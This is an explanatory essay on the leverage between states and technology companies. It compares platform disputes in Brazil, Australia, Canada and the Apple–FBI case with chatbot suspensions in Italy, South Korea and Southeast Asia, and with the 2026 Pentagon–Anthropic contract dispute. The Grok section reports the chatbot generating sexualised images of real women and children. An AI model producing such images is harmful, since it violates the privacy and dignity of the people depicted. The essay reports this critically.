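# Where platform confrontation precedents fail to predict disputes with AI developers

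## What did disputes between states and online platforms teach about leverage?

States and technology companies come into conflict when a government, court or regulator demands something, such as the removal of posts, a payment or access to a locked phone, and the company refuses. For about twenty years, most of these disputes concerned online platforms, which are services such as X and Facebook whose value comes mainly from the users, sellers or publishers on them. More recently, states have come into conflict with AI developers, the companies that train large general-purpose AI models. In 2026 the US government had two disputes with one of them, Anthropic. The platform cases are a good guide to how disputes with AI developers will go only where the two kinds of company depend on the same things.

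Besides the law, the outcome of these disputes depends on leverage, which is one side's ability to make the other accept worse terms because the other would lose more if negotiations failed. How much a side would lose depends on its outside option, which is what it can get without an agreement. A company shut out of one country still earns money in others, and a government that breaks with one supplier may be able to use another.

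Unlike platforms, AI developers own model weights, the very large set of numbers that training a model produces. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. If a model is open-weight, anyone can download and run its weights. Outsiders can use a closed model only through a service that the developer or its partners run.

States also differ in what they control. The home state is where the company is incorporated and has its leadership. A host state has the company's data centers, and a supplier state controls chips or chipmaking equipment that the company needs. In a market state, the company only has customers. One government can hold several of these positions, as the US does toward OpenAI, but most governments are only market states toward the large AI developers. Most of the well-known platform disputes were also between a market state and an American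 company, and Brazil's fight with X in 2024 is the clearest case of the state winning.

### Brazil blocks X

Human Rights Watch (2024) traced the dispute between X and Brazil's Supreme Court to orders to suspend accounts that were harassing a federal police officer and publishing photographs of him and his family. The officer had worked on investigations led by Alexandre de Moraes, the justice who issued the orders. For three weeks X neither obeyed nor appealed. On August 17 it closed its Brazilian office. According to Silicon UK's *Brazil Unfreezes Starlink, X Bank Accounts After Funds Transfer*, it did so because its owner, Elon Musk, objected that the court was trying to hold the company's local representative personally responsible.

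The closure gave the court a simpler case than the posts had. In the decision suspending X, Moraes (2024) relied on the Brazilian Civil Code, which requires a foreign company operating in the country to keep a representative there who can receive court papers. Without one, anyone suing the company has to send requests through foreign courts, which can take so long that the suit becomes pointless. Moraes gave X 24 hours to name a representative. The deadline passed on August 29 without a reply, and the next day he suspended the service until X obeyed the outstanding orders, paid its fines and named one.

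Moraes also sought money from Starlink, Musk's satellite internet business. He reasoned that X's Brazilian company and two Starlink companies in Brazil formed a de facto economic group under Musk's command, so each was liable for the others' fines. The court froze Starlink's accounts. Starlink protested that it had no part in the case, but another justice rejected its appeal, according to Carvalho's *Twitter/X ban ratified by Supreme Court of Brazil* (2024). In September the court moved 18.35 million reais from the frozen X and Starlink accounts to the treasury, JURIST's *Brazil justice unblocks X and Starlink bank accounts* (2024) reports.

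The court was more careful with intermediaries, the companies a service needs to operate or sell. Moraes first ordered Apple and Google to remove X from their app stores within five days, along with virtual private network (VPN) apps, which can get around a block by hiding a user's location. He suspended that part of the order the same day to spare other companies possibly unnecessary disruption. He kept a fine of 50,000 reais a day, about $8,900, for anyone who used a VPN to reach X. All five judges on the panel upheld the suspension of X.

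X held out for a little over five weeks. It briefly came back online in mid-September through a technical workaround, which it called inadvertent, and went offline again when Moraes threatened further fines. It then gave in on every point. Agência Brasil's *Justice Moraes orders unblocking of social network X in Brazil* (2024) records that the company reinstated its legal representative, paid fines of 28.6 million reais and was allowed back online by an order of October 8.

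The fines came to about $5.2 million, which was little for a company Musk had bought for $44 billion two years before, so they can hardly explain the retreat alone. The Brazilian market probably explains more of it. It was X's sixth-biggest, according to The Star's *Brazil top court lifts Starlink, X bank account freeze* (2024). X had 22 million users there, and many of them, including President Lula, had moved to Threads or Bluesky, although Sahmkow (2024), in *Brazil lifts ban on Elon Musk’s X after platform complies*, noted that neither rival had come close to X's audience. Brazil had suspended the messaging service Telegram in 2022 for the same reason, the lack of a legal representative, and Congresso em Foco recalled that Telegram returned once it had named one.

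### Facebook leaves the news out

A market state did less well when the company could withdraw one part of its service and keep the rest. In early 2021 the Australian parliament was about to pass a code that would require large platforms to negotiate with news publishers over payment. If the talks failed, an arbitrator would impose one of the proposed deals. Facebook responded in February by removing news from its Australian service, and within a week the government had amended the code.

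The amendments made arbitration a last resort and promised a platform advance notice before the code would apply to it, according to DW's *Facebook to restore Australia news pages*. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Facebook refriends Australia after last-minute changes to media code* (2021) reports that the amendments also let Facebook and Google escape the code if the companies convinced the government that they had struck enough deals outside it. Facebook agreed terms with one publisher, Seven West Media, and resumed talks with another, Nine. News returned after eight days, by which time the code had passed. The outcome gave publishers money but left Facebook in control of whether news appeared on its service.

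Canada expected something similar from its own Online News Act of 2023. Instead, Meta, Facebook's renamed parent company, blocked news links on Facebook and Instagram that August and did not restore them. The act covers companies that make news available to people in Canada. Meta's position, as the law professor Michael Geist described it in 2024, is that a service without news links falls outside that definition and owes publishers nothing. Geist attributed the contrast with Australia to "different law, different time".

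Canadian users hardly punished Meta for removing news from their feeds. Research reported by GZERO Media found that many Canadians didn't know the news was gone and apparently weren't looking for it elsewhere. Publishers lost the views they had been getting from Meta. The US, Meta's home country, backed it by naming Canada's Online News Act as a trade irritant. Global News reported that by January 2026 Ottawa was still in talks with the company.

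Meta's block on news in Canada was still in place in November 2026, though preliminary talks were under way (Murray, 2026, *Canada and Meta are talking again, but Facebook's news blackout remains*). Rachel Curran, Meta's head of public policy in Canada, called a return of news "very likely" and expected it to come through the trade talks between Canada and the US (Shankar, 2026, *News 'very likely' coming back to Meta platforms in Canada*). Her prediction may be a negotiating line. *Meta Pressures Canadian Government to Modify or Lift Online News Act* (Heer, 2026) treats it as a pressure tactic, but still expects Ottawa to rewrite or rescind the act. Marc Miller, the minister responsible, had conceded that the act and a companion law on streaming had not worked as quickly as the government hoped. *Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act* (MediaPolicy.ca, 2026) interprets his remark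 as a conspicuous failure to endorse the act. After three years, the government seems to be the side changing its position.

### Apple refuses the FBI

The dispute between Apple and the FBI was different because the demand came from Apple's own government. Two attackers had killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015, and the FBI wanted to read one attacker's work iPhone. The phone could erase its data after ten wrong passcodes. On February 16, 2016, a federal magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would remove this and other limits on guessing, so that the FBI could try every combination. The judge relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue orders they need to do their work.

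Apple refused, arguing that the software, once written, would endanger every iPhone and that other governments would ask for it too. The government could not sensibly threaten to close the American market to Apple, and it could not write the software itself, since an iPhone accepts only system software that carries Apple's digital signature. Both sides therefore prepared for a long court fight. On March 21, the day before the hearing, the Justice Department asked for a delay. A week later it announced that it had opened the phone with an outside party's help, and it dropped the case. The FBI no longer needed Apple's consent because someone else could sell it access to the phone. No higher court ruled on whether the government could compel a company to write such software.

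### The expectations they left

Officials and companies could draw fairly consistent expectations from disputes like these. A state's main leverage is access to its market. It can also put pressure on a company through local staff and money, since its courts can summon an employee or freeze an account without help from abroad. The company's main leverage is its users, who would miss the service and might blame the government for its loss. The company's core asset stays out of the state's reach. Brazil could act against X's office, representative and bank accounts, but not the software or servers that ran the network. The best-known asset of this kind is TikTok's recommendation algorithm, which China placed under export control in 2020.

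*Are We All Amazon Primed?* (Culpepper and Thelen, 2020) gives the fullest account of the company's side. It argues that politicians defer to some technology companies more than lobbying or campaign money would predict because they fear the voters who rely on those companies' services every day. An older theory held that governments fear disinvestment, such as a carmaker closing its factory if regulated too hard. That theory fits Google and Facebook badly, since they employ relatively few people and nobody expects them to stop investing in their services. Culpepper and Thelen call the influence that comes from voters' reliance "platform power" and distinguish it from monopoly. People also depend on their electricity company, but they don't like it and want the state to keep it in check, whereas they like Amazon and side with it against the regulator.

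Uber used its riders as leverage against American cities. When a city threatened to regulate it, the company would add a tab to its app that let riders send the city government their objection at the push of a button.

Culpepper and Thelen argue that the alliance between a platform and its users can break when an issue sets their interests against each other, or when it leads people to think as citizens rather than consumers. In Denmark, Uber's opponents focused the debate on tax evasion by drivers, and hence on who pays for the welfare state, and Uber lost. Users also give a platform less leverage over a government if they cannot vote in its elections. Airbnb was weak against the city governments of New York and Barcelona because its guests live elsewhere, and it took its lobbying to the European Commission, where it could speak for travelers from across the continent. Courts and independent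 regulators do not depend on users' votes. Facebook spent $45 million in India on a campaign for a free, stripped-down internet service, but the telecommunications regulator ruled against it.

These cases illustrate the theory rather than test it, as the paper acknowledges, but Brazil fits it well. A court imposed the block, 22 million users could not sway the court, and X gave in. Canada fits less well. Meta had no crowd of angry users behind it and did not need one, because people kept opening Facebook without the news. Users' attachment to a platform can therefore help a company in two ways. They may protest when the state takes the service away, or they may stay when the company makes it worse.

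### A simple model of the bargain

Economists use a simple rule to show how outside options shape a deal. Suppose two sides can share something of value if they agree, and each has an outside option, which is what it gets if they don't. The surplus is the value of the deal minus the combined value of the two outside options. Under this rule, each side gets the value of its outside option plus half the surplus. The mathematician John Nash derived the rule in 1950 from a few conditions on a reasonable bargain, including that the parties waste nothing and that parties in equal positions get equal shares.

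Suppose a deal between a state and a company is worth 100, and that without a deal the state would get 20 and the company 30. The deal creates a surplus of 50, and each side gets half of it, 25, in addition to what it would have had anyway. The state ends up with 45 and the company with 55. Splitting the full 100 evenly would not be stable, because the state would lose 30 if the deal broke down and the company would lose only 20. The company could hold out for more until both stood to lose the same amount.

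If a substitute appears, as one did for the FBI, and raises the state's outside option to 50, the surplus shrinks to 20 and the state gets 60 to the company's 40. The company loses 15 because the state can manage better without it, even though the company is no worse at what it does and its own fallback has not changed.

| Situation | State's outside option | Company's outside option | State gets | Company gets |
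|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 30 | 45 | 55 |
| The state finds a substitute | 50 | 30 | 60 | 40 |
| The state ruins the company's fallback | 20 | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| A block costs both sides 10 | 10 | 20 | 45 | 55 |
| The company does well without a deal | 20 | 85 | no deal | no deal |

The state's share is half of the total you get by adding its own fallback to 100 and subtracting the company's, so only the difference between the two fallbacks matters. The state therefore gains as much from worsening the company's fallback as from improving its own by the same amount, for instance by finding a substitute. The freezing of Starlink's accounts can be understood this way, since it made defiance more expensive for Musk without making X less useful to Brazilians. A block that hurts both sides equally leaves the state's share unchanged. The loss to users therefore affects the bargain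 as well as their rights, and Human Rights Watch listed free expression and access to information among the things that millions of Brazilians lost. In the last row, the two fallbacks add up to 105, which is more than any deal could yield, so there is nothing to divide. Canada's long news blackout may be an example. If news links are worth less to Meta than publishers want for them, no deal on those terms could have suited both sides, however well they bargained.

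The arithmetic works only if both sides know all the numbers, and they rarely do. Geist recounts that supporters of the Canadian bill spent months reassuring the government about Meta's threat to leave, which suggests that Ottawa greatly underestimated the company's outside option. The numbers also change as a dispute continues. X had reason to fear that its users would settle on other platforms with each further week, whereas Meta could hold out for three years.

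The model also leaves out reputation. In it the parties meet only once, but a company that yields to one government invites the same demand from others. In 2021 Josh Frydenberg, Australia's treasurer, called his country a "proxy battle for the world" and said he thought Facebook and Google knew it, The Express Tribune reported. Concern for precedent can make a company fight over a sum it could easily pay, or over a single phone, as Apple did. But it doesn't always make a company resist. Brazil's prosecutor-general, in an opinion that Moraes quoted, cited a press report that Musk had obeyed hundreds of removal orders from India and Turkey without complaint.

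Law limits what the parties can trade. Moraes set three conditions for unblocking X rather than negotiating with it, and X could meet them, appeal or stay blocked. A judge who offered to halve the fine in exchange for partial compliance would no longer be acting as a judge. Law can also protect the company, as it did when the US government needed a court's backing to force Apple to act.

A state seldom bargains as a single party. On February 29, 2016, while the FBI was pressing Apple in California, a federal magistrate judge in Brooklyn refused the government a similar order in a drug case. In Canada, the minister who must defend the Online News Act belongs to a government that also wants a trade agreement with Washington. Politicians in a company's home country may take its side, as the US House Judiciary Committee did when it attacked Brazilian justice Alexandre de Moraes's takedown orders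 as censorship of American speech. These officials differ on how much harm a breakdown in negotiations would do, and a company can look for the one who fears it most.

### What AI developers may change

The expectations from the platform era hold only under certain assumptions about the company and the state, and AI developers give reason to doubt each of these:

- The company needs little from the state except customers. An AI developer also needs scarce chips, large data centers and cloud partners, so host and supplier states may have levers that Brazil never had over X.
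- Users cannot easily replace the service. People stay on X because other people are there. A customer of one AI model can often move to another, or run an open-weight model without any company's permission.
- The state regulates the service but does not depend on it. Brazil's courts and ministries could work without X. A military or an intelligence agency that has built a model into its operations may not be able to drop it in a week, and then the state's own outside option is poor.
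- The home state defends its company abroad, or at least leaves it in business. Apple's case was a partial exception, over one phone. The disputes with Anthropic in 2026 were a larger one.
- The core asset is out of the state's reach, and of little use to anyone who takes it. A copy of Facebook's code without Facebook's users is worth very little, whereas a copy of a model's weights, with enough chips to run them, is the working product.
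- Both sides can undo what they have done. X returned to Brazil after about forty days and Facebook restored the news in Australia after eight, but nobody can recall model weights once other people have downloaded them.

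## What happens when a state suspends an AI chatbot?

Several governments have cut off access to a chatbot until the company made changes, as Brazil did with X. Italy suspended OpenAI's ChatGPT in 2023. Italy and South Korea acted against DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, in 2025, and three Southeast Asian countries blocked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, in January 2026. Most of these disputes ended within weeks, usually after the company promised fairly modest changes.

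### ChatGPT in Italy

On March 20, 2023, a fault in ChatGPT briefly showed some users other people's chats and payment details. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It acted under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy, but OpenAI still under review* (2023), the Garante had objections besides the leak. It saw no legal basis for collecting personal data in bulk to train a model, and it faulted OpenAI for telling users too little about how it used their data and doing too little to keep out children under 13. OpenAI had 20 days to respond or risk a fine of up to €20 million or 4 percent of its annual revenue.

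OpenAI carried out the block itself by cutting off access from internet addresses in Italy. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government. Not everyone in the government supported the ban. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports that Matteo Salvini, the deputy prime minister, called ChatGPT a work tool for many young people and companies and worried that Italy would fall behind the rest of Europe.

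The Garante set its terms on April 11. By the end of the month, according to Garante privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023), OpenAI had to publish a clear notice about its use of data and ask users in Italy to confirm that they were adults. It had to stop citing its contract with users as the legal ground for training on their data, and rely instead on consent or on "legitimate interest", which can allow a company to use data without asking. It also had to let people object to the use of their data, whether or not they used ChatGPT, and have false statements about themselves corrected, or erased if correction proved technically impossible. OpenAI could run an information campaign in the Italian media and introduce a proper age-verification system later in the year.

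OpenAI could do most of this with web pages and forms, without training a new model. ChatGPT returned on April 28, after four weeks, and ANSA's *ChatGPT available in Italy again* (2023) quotes a company spokesman as saying OpenAI had "met or clarified" the Garante's points. OpenAI applied the changes across Europe, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*. It had good reason to, since regulators in France, Spain and Germany had announced their own investigations in April.

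The Garante did not fine OpenAI until November 2024, when it imposed a €15 million penalty. It held that the company had failed to report the leak, had trained its models without first identifying a legal basis, and had fallen short on privacy notices and age checks. It also held that OpenAI had never run the information campaign the regulator ordered in April 2023. If so, the company got its Italian users back without doing everything the regulator had demanded.

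OpenAI challenged the fine in court. A judge in Rome suspended it in March 2025, on condition that the company guarantee the full amount, and annulled it a year later. Tribunale di Roma (2026) decided the case on jurisdiction alone. Under the GDPR, a company with its main European office in one EU country normally answers to that country's regulator, which leads cross-border cases. Ireland's regulator had recognized OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as such an office in February 2024. The judge held that the Irish regulator had authority over the Italian case from then on, even though the Garante had lawfully opened it the month before.

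*Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), by the law firm ADVANT Nctm, notes that national regulators can still take urgent temporary measures. Italy may therefore be able to suspend a chatbot in an emergency even where it cannot fine the developer. OpenAI escaped a fine by opening an office in another EU country, whereas X gave the Brazilian court grounds for a block by closing its office in Brazil.

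### What the ban cost Italy

A state's leverage from blocking a chatbot depends partly on what its own people lose, and Italy's ban offers a rare chance to measure that loss. The ban came without warning and affected one country while its neighbors kept their access. Economists could therefore estimate its effect by subtracting the change in similar countries from the change in Italy over the same days, provided that Italy would otherwise have changed as the others did.

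Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, applied this method to about 8,200 programmers in Italy, Austria and France who used GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. Among Italian users who listed an employer or other organization, the ban lowered the daily chance of publishing a release, a finished version of a program offered for download, by 1.2 percentage points from a baseline of about 2.4 percent. This effect, which they reported as a fall of around 50 percent in Italian output, covered the first two working days and was gone over the next three. The other measures of output did not change significantly.

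A year later the same economists replaced that paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky 2024), and reached a different result. They followed more than 36,000 GitHub users, added Spain to the comparison and looked at four working days on either side of the ban. They found no significant effect on overall output, though Italian users closed fewer "issues", the bug reports and requests attached to a project. Less experienced users, meaning those who had opened their accounts in 2017 or later, did more. For two days they were about 10 percent more likely to do some productive work on the site, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes.

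One explanation is that ChatGPT in early 2023 wrote a lot of faulty code, which beginners took longer to spot and repair. ChatGPT may also have distracted them. The data show what people did on GitHub but not who had been using ChatGPT, so they can't be used to tell these explanations apart.

Some Italians also got around the ban. To estimate how many, Kreitmeir and Raschky used data from the other EU countries to predict how Italians would have behaved without it. Google searches about VPNs were 52 points above the prediction on a 0-to-100 index on the first working day, and averaged about 21 points above it over the week. Because people who search for a VPN may not use one, the economists also looked at Tor, a network that hides a user's location. Use of its unlisted entry points, which are harder to block, rose by roughly 9 percent, while use of the ordinary ones barely changed. Many employers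 forbid such tools on their networks, so the ban was probably harder to get around in offices than at home.

Bertomeu and colleagues estimated the ban's effect on share prices. They matched 228 listed Italian companies with 228 from elsewhere in Europe by industry, size and profitability. They then compared companies in information and professional services, where ChatGPT could help with many tasks, with companies in less exposed industries. During the ban, shares in the exposed Italian companies did about 9 percent worse than these comparisons would predict. The Italian market as a whole showed no significant reaction.

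A nine percent loss is hard to explain by four weeks without a chatbot. A share price reflects many years of expected profits, and ChatGPT had been public for only four months. The exposed shares also did not recover noticeably in the two months after ChatGPT returned, which Bertomeu and colleagues suggest may reflect lasting doubts about regulation. If so, investors were reacting to what Italy or the EU might do next. The estimate also weights companies by market value, so a few large ones could account for much of it.

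The evidence on financial analysts is more convincing because it compares people covering the same company. Analysts based in Italy became about 11 percent less likely than foreign ones to issue a forecast for a given Italian company in a given month. The published version of the study, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), adds that the Italian analysts' reports showed fewer signs of AI-written text during the ban and that forecasts became less accurate. Its abstract does not mention the 9 percent figure.

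The studies suggest that the ban did Italy little harm. The same ban would probably do more harm today, because far more people use chatbots and companies have built models into software that runs all day without anyone typing a question. Shutting off such software can stop work altogether, whereas in April 2023 most users lost an assistant they had managed without the previous autumn. The ban's benefit to beginners has probably disappeared or reversed. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a test in which 52 percent of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions were wrong, but today's models are far better at writing code.

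However, users now have more chatbots to choose from. Kreitmeir and Raschky list Google's Bard among the alternatives that stayed available to Italians, but Bertomeu and colleagues record that Google did not launch it in the EU until July 2023. The studies therefore measured the loss of the one chatbot most people had heard of. Blocking a single company's chatbot today might harm a country less than one would expect from the chatbot's number of users, while blocking all chatbots would do much more harm than anything measured in 2023. The rush to VPNs is the result most likely to recur, since it depends little on how good the model is.

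### DeepSeek denies it is in Italy

DeepSeek released its app worldwide in January 2025, and millions of people downloaded it within days. On January 28 the Garante asked the two Chinese companies behind it how they handled Italians' data. They replied that they had not entered the Italian market, had no plans to, and were not subject to EU law. They had also removed the app from Italian app stores.

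The Garante found this "entirely unsatisfactory", according to Garante privacy's *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025), and on January 30 it ordered the companies to stop processing Italian users' data immediately, with no end date. In the order, Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), the regulator objected that DeepSeek stored the data in China, published its privacy policy only in English and had appointed no representative in the EU. The order also notes that the website still worked that day for anyone who had already registered. Italians had lost access to the app, but the companies had withdrawn it themselves before the order came.

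The model also remained available without DeepSeek's app or website. DeepSeek publishes its weights, and datenschutz notizen's *Italian data protection authority bans DeepSeek for Italian market* notes that anyone may use and modify the model and its code. Nova AI, an app operated from Turkey, offers paying customers DeepSeek's model alongside those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to PPC Land's *Italy forces DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI to warn users about hallucinations* (2026).

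This was a limited defeat for the Garante, because its complaint was about data going to DeepSeek, and someone who runs the weights on their own computer sends DeepSeek nothing. If the complaint had been about what the model wrote, every downloaded copy would have had the same problem.

A different Italian regulator, the consumer protection authority (AGCM), got further with DeepSeek. In April 2025 it opened a case over DeepSeek's failure to warn Italians clearly about "hallucinations", the false statements that language models present as fact. It tried to notify the companies, received no reply, and published the notice in its bulletin in June. By September DeepSeek had hired Italian lawyers and was offering commitments. The companies had earlier denied being in Italy, but in DeepSeek's *Formulario impegni* (2025) they promised Italian terms of use for anyone with an Italian internet address,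 a permanent warning in Italian below the chat box, and another warning after answers on medical, legal or financial questions.

DeepSeek also promised to reduce hallucinations by filtering its training data, penalizing false answers in training and letting the model search the web. The document describes several of these steps as already done. The AGCM accepted the commitments in December without finding a violation or imposing a fine. As PPC Land points out, DeepSeek has to report that it has put the measures in place but does not have to show that the model makes fewer mistakes.

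South Korea's suspension was milder and had a clear end. DeepSeek stopped new downloads of its app there on February 15, 2025, at the urging of the country's privacy regulator. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website stayed open. DeepSeek admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean law. The app returned to the stores about ten weeks later, on April 28. By then, DeepSeek had named a local representative, revised its privacy policy and stopped sending users' prompts to an affiliate of ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company.

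### Grok in Southeast Asia

The Grok dispute concerned what the model produced. Users of X could ask Grok to edit photographs of real people, and many used it to undress women and, in some cases, children. After an international outcry, the company limited image generation to paying users. Ng and Tarigan reported in *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (2026) that Indonesia blocked Grok anyway on January 10, 2026, and Malaysia did so the next day. Indonesian officials said Grok lacked effective safeguards against pornographic images made from photographs of Indonesians, and that this threatened people's privacy and rights over their own image. The Philippines later blocked Grok too.

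Malaysia's regulator had already written to X and xAI that month demanding stronger safeguards. According to Berry (2026), in *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images*, the companies responded by pointing to their tools for users to report abuse, and the regulator judged that insufficient. Reporting tools make some sense for a platform where strangers post the offending material, but here the company's own model was making the pictures, and the company could stop it.

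Malaysia lifted its block in late January, after X took additional safety measures. RTHK's *Indonesia to restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot* (2026) reports that Indonesia restored access on February 1, after 22 days, in return for a written commitment from X. X promised stronger technical safeguards, limits on certain features, tighter internal rules and a procedure for handling incidents, according to Marketing-Interactive's *Grok returns to Indonesia after brief regulatory pause*. The article also reports that the Philippines was considering lifting its ban after similar promises from xAI. Indonesian officials said they would test the safeguards themselves and suspend Grok again if they found violations, Newsday reported.

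The Grok case is a poor test of what a state can do to a chatbot maker, because Grok was also a feature of X. The images spread on X, and X signed the promise to Indonesia. X also faced threats from larger markets. Britain's media regulator had opened an investigation that could end in a fine of up to 10 percent of X's qualifying worldwide revenue or a court order blocking the site. The EU opened its own investigation in late January. Musk's companies would probably have had to restrain Grok even if Indonesia and Malaysia had done nothing.

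### How a chatbot differs from a social network

When Brazil blocked X, moving to Threads or Bluesky was useful to a user only if enough others moved too. A chatbot remains about as useful to someone even if all their friends stop using it, so users of a blocked chatbot can switch to another without waiting for anyone else. This makes the block easier for the public to bear and gives the company reason to worry that some users will not come back.

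A chatbot's usefulness doesn't depend on other people using it, which makes a block easier to evade. Someone who uses a VPN to reach a blocked social network gets less out of it because fewer of their compatriots are there, but someone who uses one to reach ChatGPT still gets the full service. A state that wants to deprive its people of a chatbot may therefore need stricter enforcement than it would for a social network, though it may not if it only wants to pressure the company.

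Switching to a rival is quick for a person with a few questions and slower for a business. A company that has connected a model to its own software has to test the replacement and may have to rewrite its instructions to the model. Saved conversations also give people a reason to stay with a service, though a weaker one than an audience gives them to stay on a social media platform. In Italy in 2023, when ChatGPT had few good rivals, many people seem to have looked for ways to regain access to it rather than switch. For programmers, the closest substitute was GitHub Copilot, which completes code as they type. It stayed available throughout, although it also ran on OpenAI's technology.

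A model can remain available in a country after the government blocks the product that made it famous. The Garante's order removed the ChatGPT website but not every service built on OpenAI's models, and Copilot remained available. Italians could still get DeepSeek's model through Nova AI or by downloading it. X, by contrast, offered Brazilians little beyond X itself. To keep a model out of its country, a government would have to find and block every product that contains it, including those sold under other names. If it objects to only one service, it can leave the others alone and spare its own businesses much of the cost.

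How the dispute ends depends most on the kind of fault. A social network can remove a post, but its users will write another, and each removal restricts what somebody may say. A chatbot's output comes from the company's own system. If that system draws naked pictures of real people, the company can block such requests for everyone, and few users will publicly demand the feature back. The filter may fail, which is why Indonesia wanted to test X's safeguards, but the company can keep improving it.

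Other faults are harder to fix. No developer knows how to stop a language model from ever stating a falsehood, and Italy's consumer authority accepted warnings and efforts to reduce the problem instead of a complete fix. A person's data may also have influenced a model's weights in ways that nobody can cleanly undo. In its April 2023 terms, the Garante allowed for a similar difficulty by accepting erasure where OpenAI could not correct a false statement.

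### Do chatbot makers give in faster than platforms?

Judging by dates alone, disputes over AI chatbots seem to end sooner than disputes with platforms. OpenAI satisfied the Garante in four weeks and X satisfied Indonesia in about three, while X held out in Brazil for more than five weeks. DeepSeek is an exception. It answered the Garante's questions by denying that EU law applied to it, and it made its first offer to the consumer authority more than five months after that case opened. Even in South Korea, where it cooperated, its app was out of the stores for longer than X was offline in Brazil. Platform disputes varied just as widely, from Facebook's eight days in Australia to its three years in Canada.

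Musk's companies offer the closest thing to a controlled comparison, since the same owner resisted Brazil and then accommodated Indonesia and Malaysia. But Brazil wanted X to suspend accounts, and Musk could present his refusal as a defense of free speech. The Southeast Asian governments wanted Grok to stop making sexual images of people without their consent. That gave him a much weaker cause to defend, and he could comply by giving up one feature. Greater patience with regulators can hardly explain the difference, since he called the British government "fascist" for threatening X over the same images.

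In the bargaining model, these demands left a large surplus. Suppose serving a country is worth 20 to a company and meeting the regulator's terms costs 1. The company will comply, but it would also comply if the country were worth only 2, so a quick settlement is very weak evidence of the regulator's leverage. If the terms cost 30, the company would do better to leave, unless it feared that larger countries would copy the demand. Italy, Indonesia and Malaysia each account for only a small share of a global chatbot company's revenue, so none of them could have extracted much by threatening only to close its own market. Italy, however, was enforcing a law that applies across the whole EU, so OpenAI had more at stake than its Italian sales.

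None of these suspensions forced a company to choose between giving up a market and making an expensive change, such as discarding a model and training another on different data. The Garante came closest in March 2023, when it objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data in bulk to train its models, but it let ChatGPT return without requiring OpenAI to retrain anything. The Garante raised the issue again when it fined OpenAI in 2024, but the court in Rome annulled the fine without deciding the issue. According to ADVANT Nctm, the matter now presumably falls to the Irish regulator.

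## What happens when a government depends on the model it is fighting over?

Italy's data protection authority did not need ChatGPT for its own work when it suspended the service. The Pentagon was less free to drop Claude, Anthropic's family of models, when it fell out with the company in early 2026 over how the military could use the models. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon gave itself six months to remove it. In the bargaining model, a government that depends on the product has a poor outside option and should have to make concessions. The Pentagon made no concessions, expelled Anthropic over about seven months, and turned to OpenAI, Google and xAI. During the same months, other parts of the government wanted Anthropic's newest model.

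### How the Pentagon came to rely on Claude

Claude reached the military through Palantir, a defense software company, and Amazon's cloud business. It was the first frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time) on the government's classified networks (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*).

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of the government's relationship with Anthropic, and the facts it sets out were mostly undisputed. A Pentagon security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version of Claude made for national security work. In July it signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200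 million, and in August Anthropic agreed to supply Claude Gov to all three branches of the federal government.

Anthropic gave these users looser terms than the public. By January 2026 they could use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection. From the start, the terms had prohibited two military uses of Claude, mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which a model could pick out a target, decide that the conditions for attacking it were met, and launch the strike.

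In fall 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, traded emails and draft contract language for three months.

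On January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense (the administration calls him the secretary of war), ordered his staff to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. After that, an exception for Anthropic would have invited every other supplier to ask for one.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said none of the Pentagon's many other vendors had raised such concerns or would ever hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause and said he would otherwise designate the company a supply-chain risk. This is a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers government systems, and it bars the supplier from certain contracts. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude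 without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on February 26.

President Trump announced the break about an hour before the deadline. He told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology at once, but allowed six months for agencies such as the Pentagon that already had it in their systems. Hegseth then ordered that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". On March 3 he signed the formal designation under two separate laws. Two days later the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its components 180 days, until the start of September, to remove Anthropic's products.

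### What each side feared

The Pentagon's reasons come mostly from a four-page memo that Michael wrote on March 2. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation if it thought the military had violated one of its limits, which would leave the Pentagon relying on "a black box controlled by a hostile party". In a later declaration, he added that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits.

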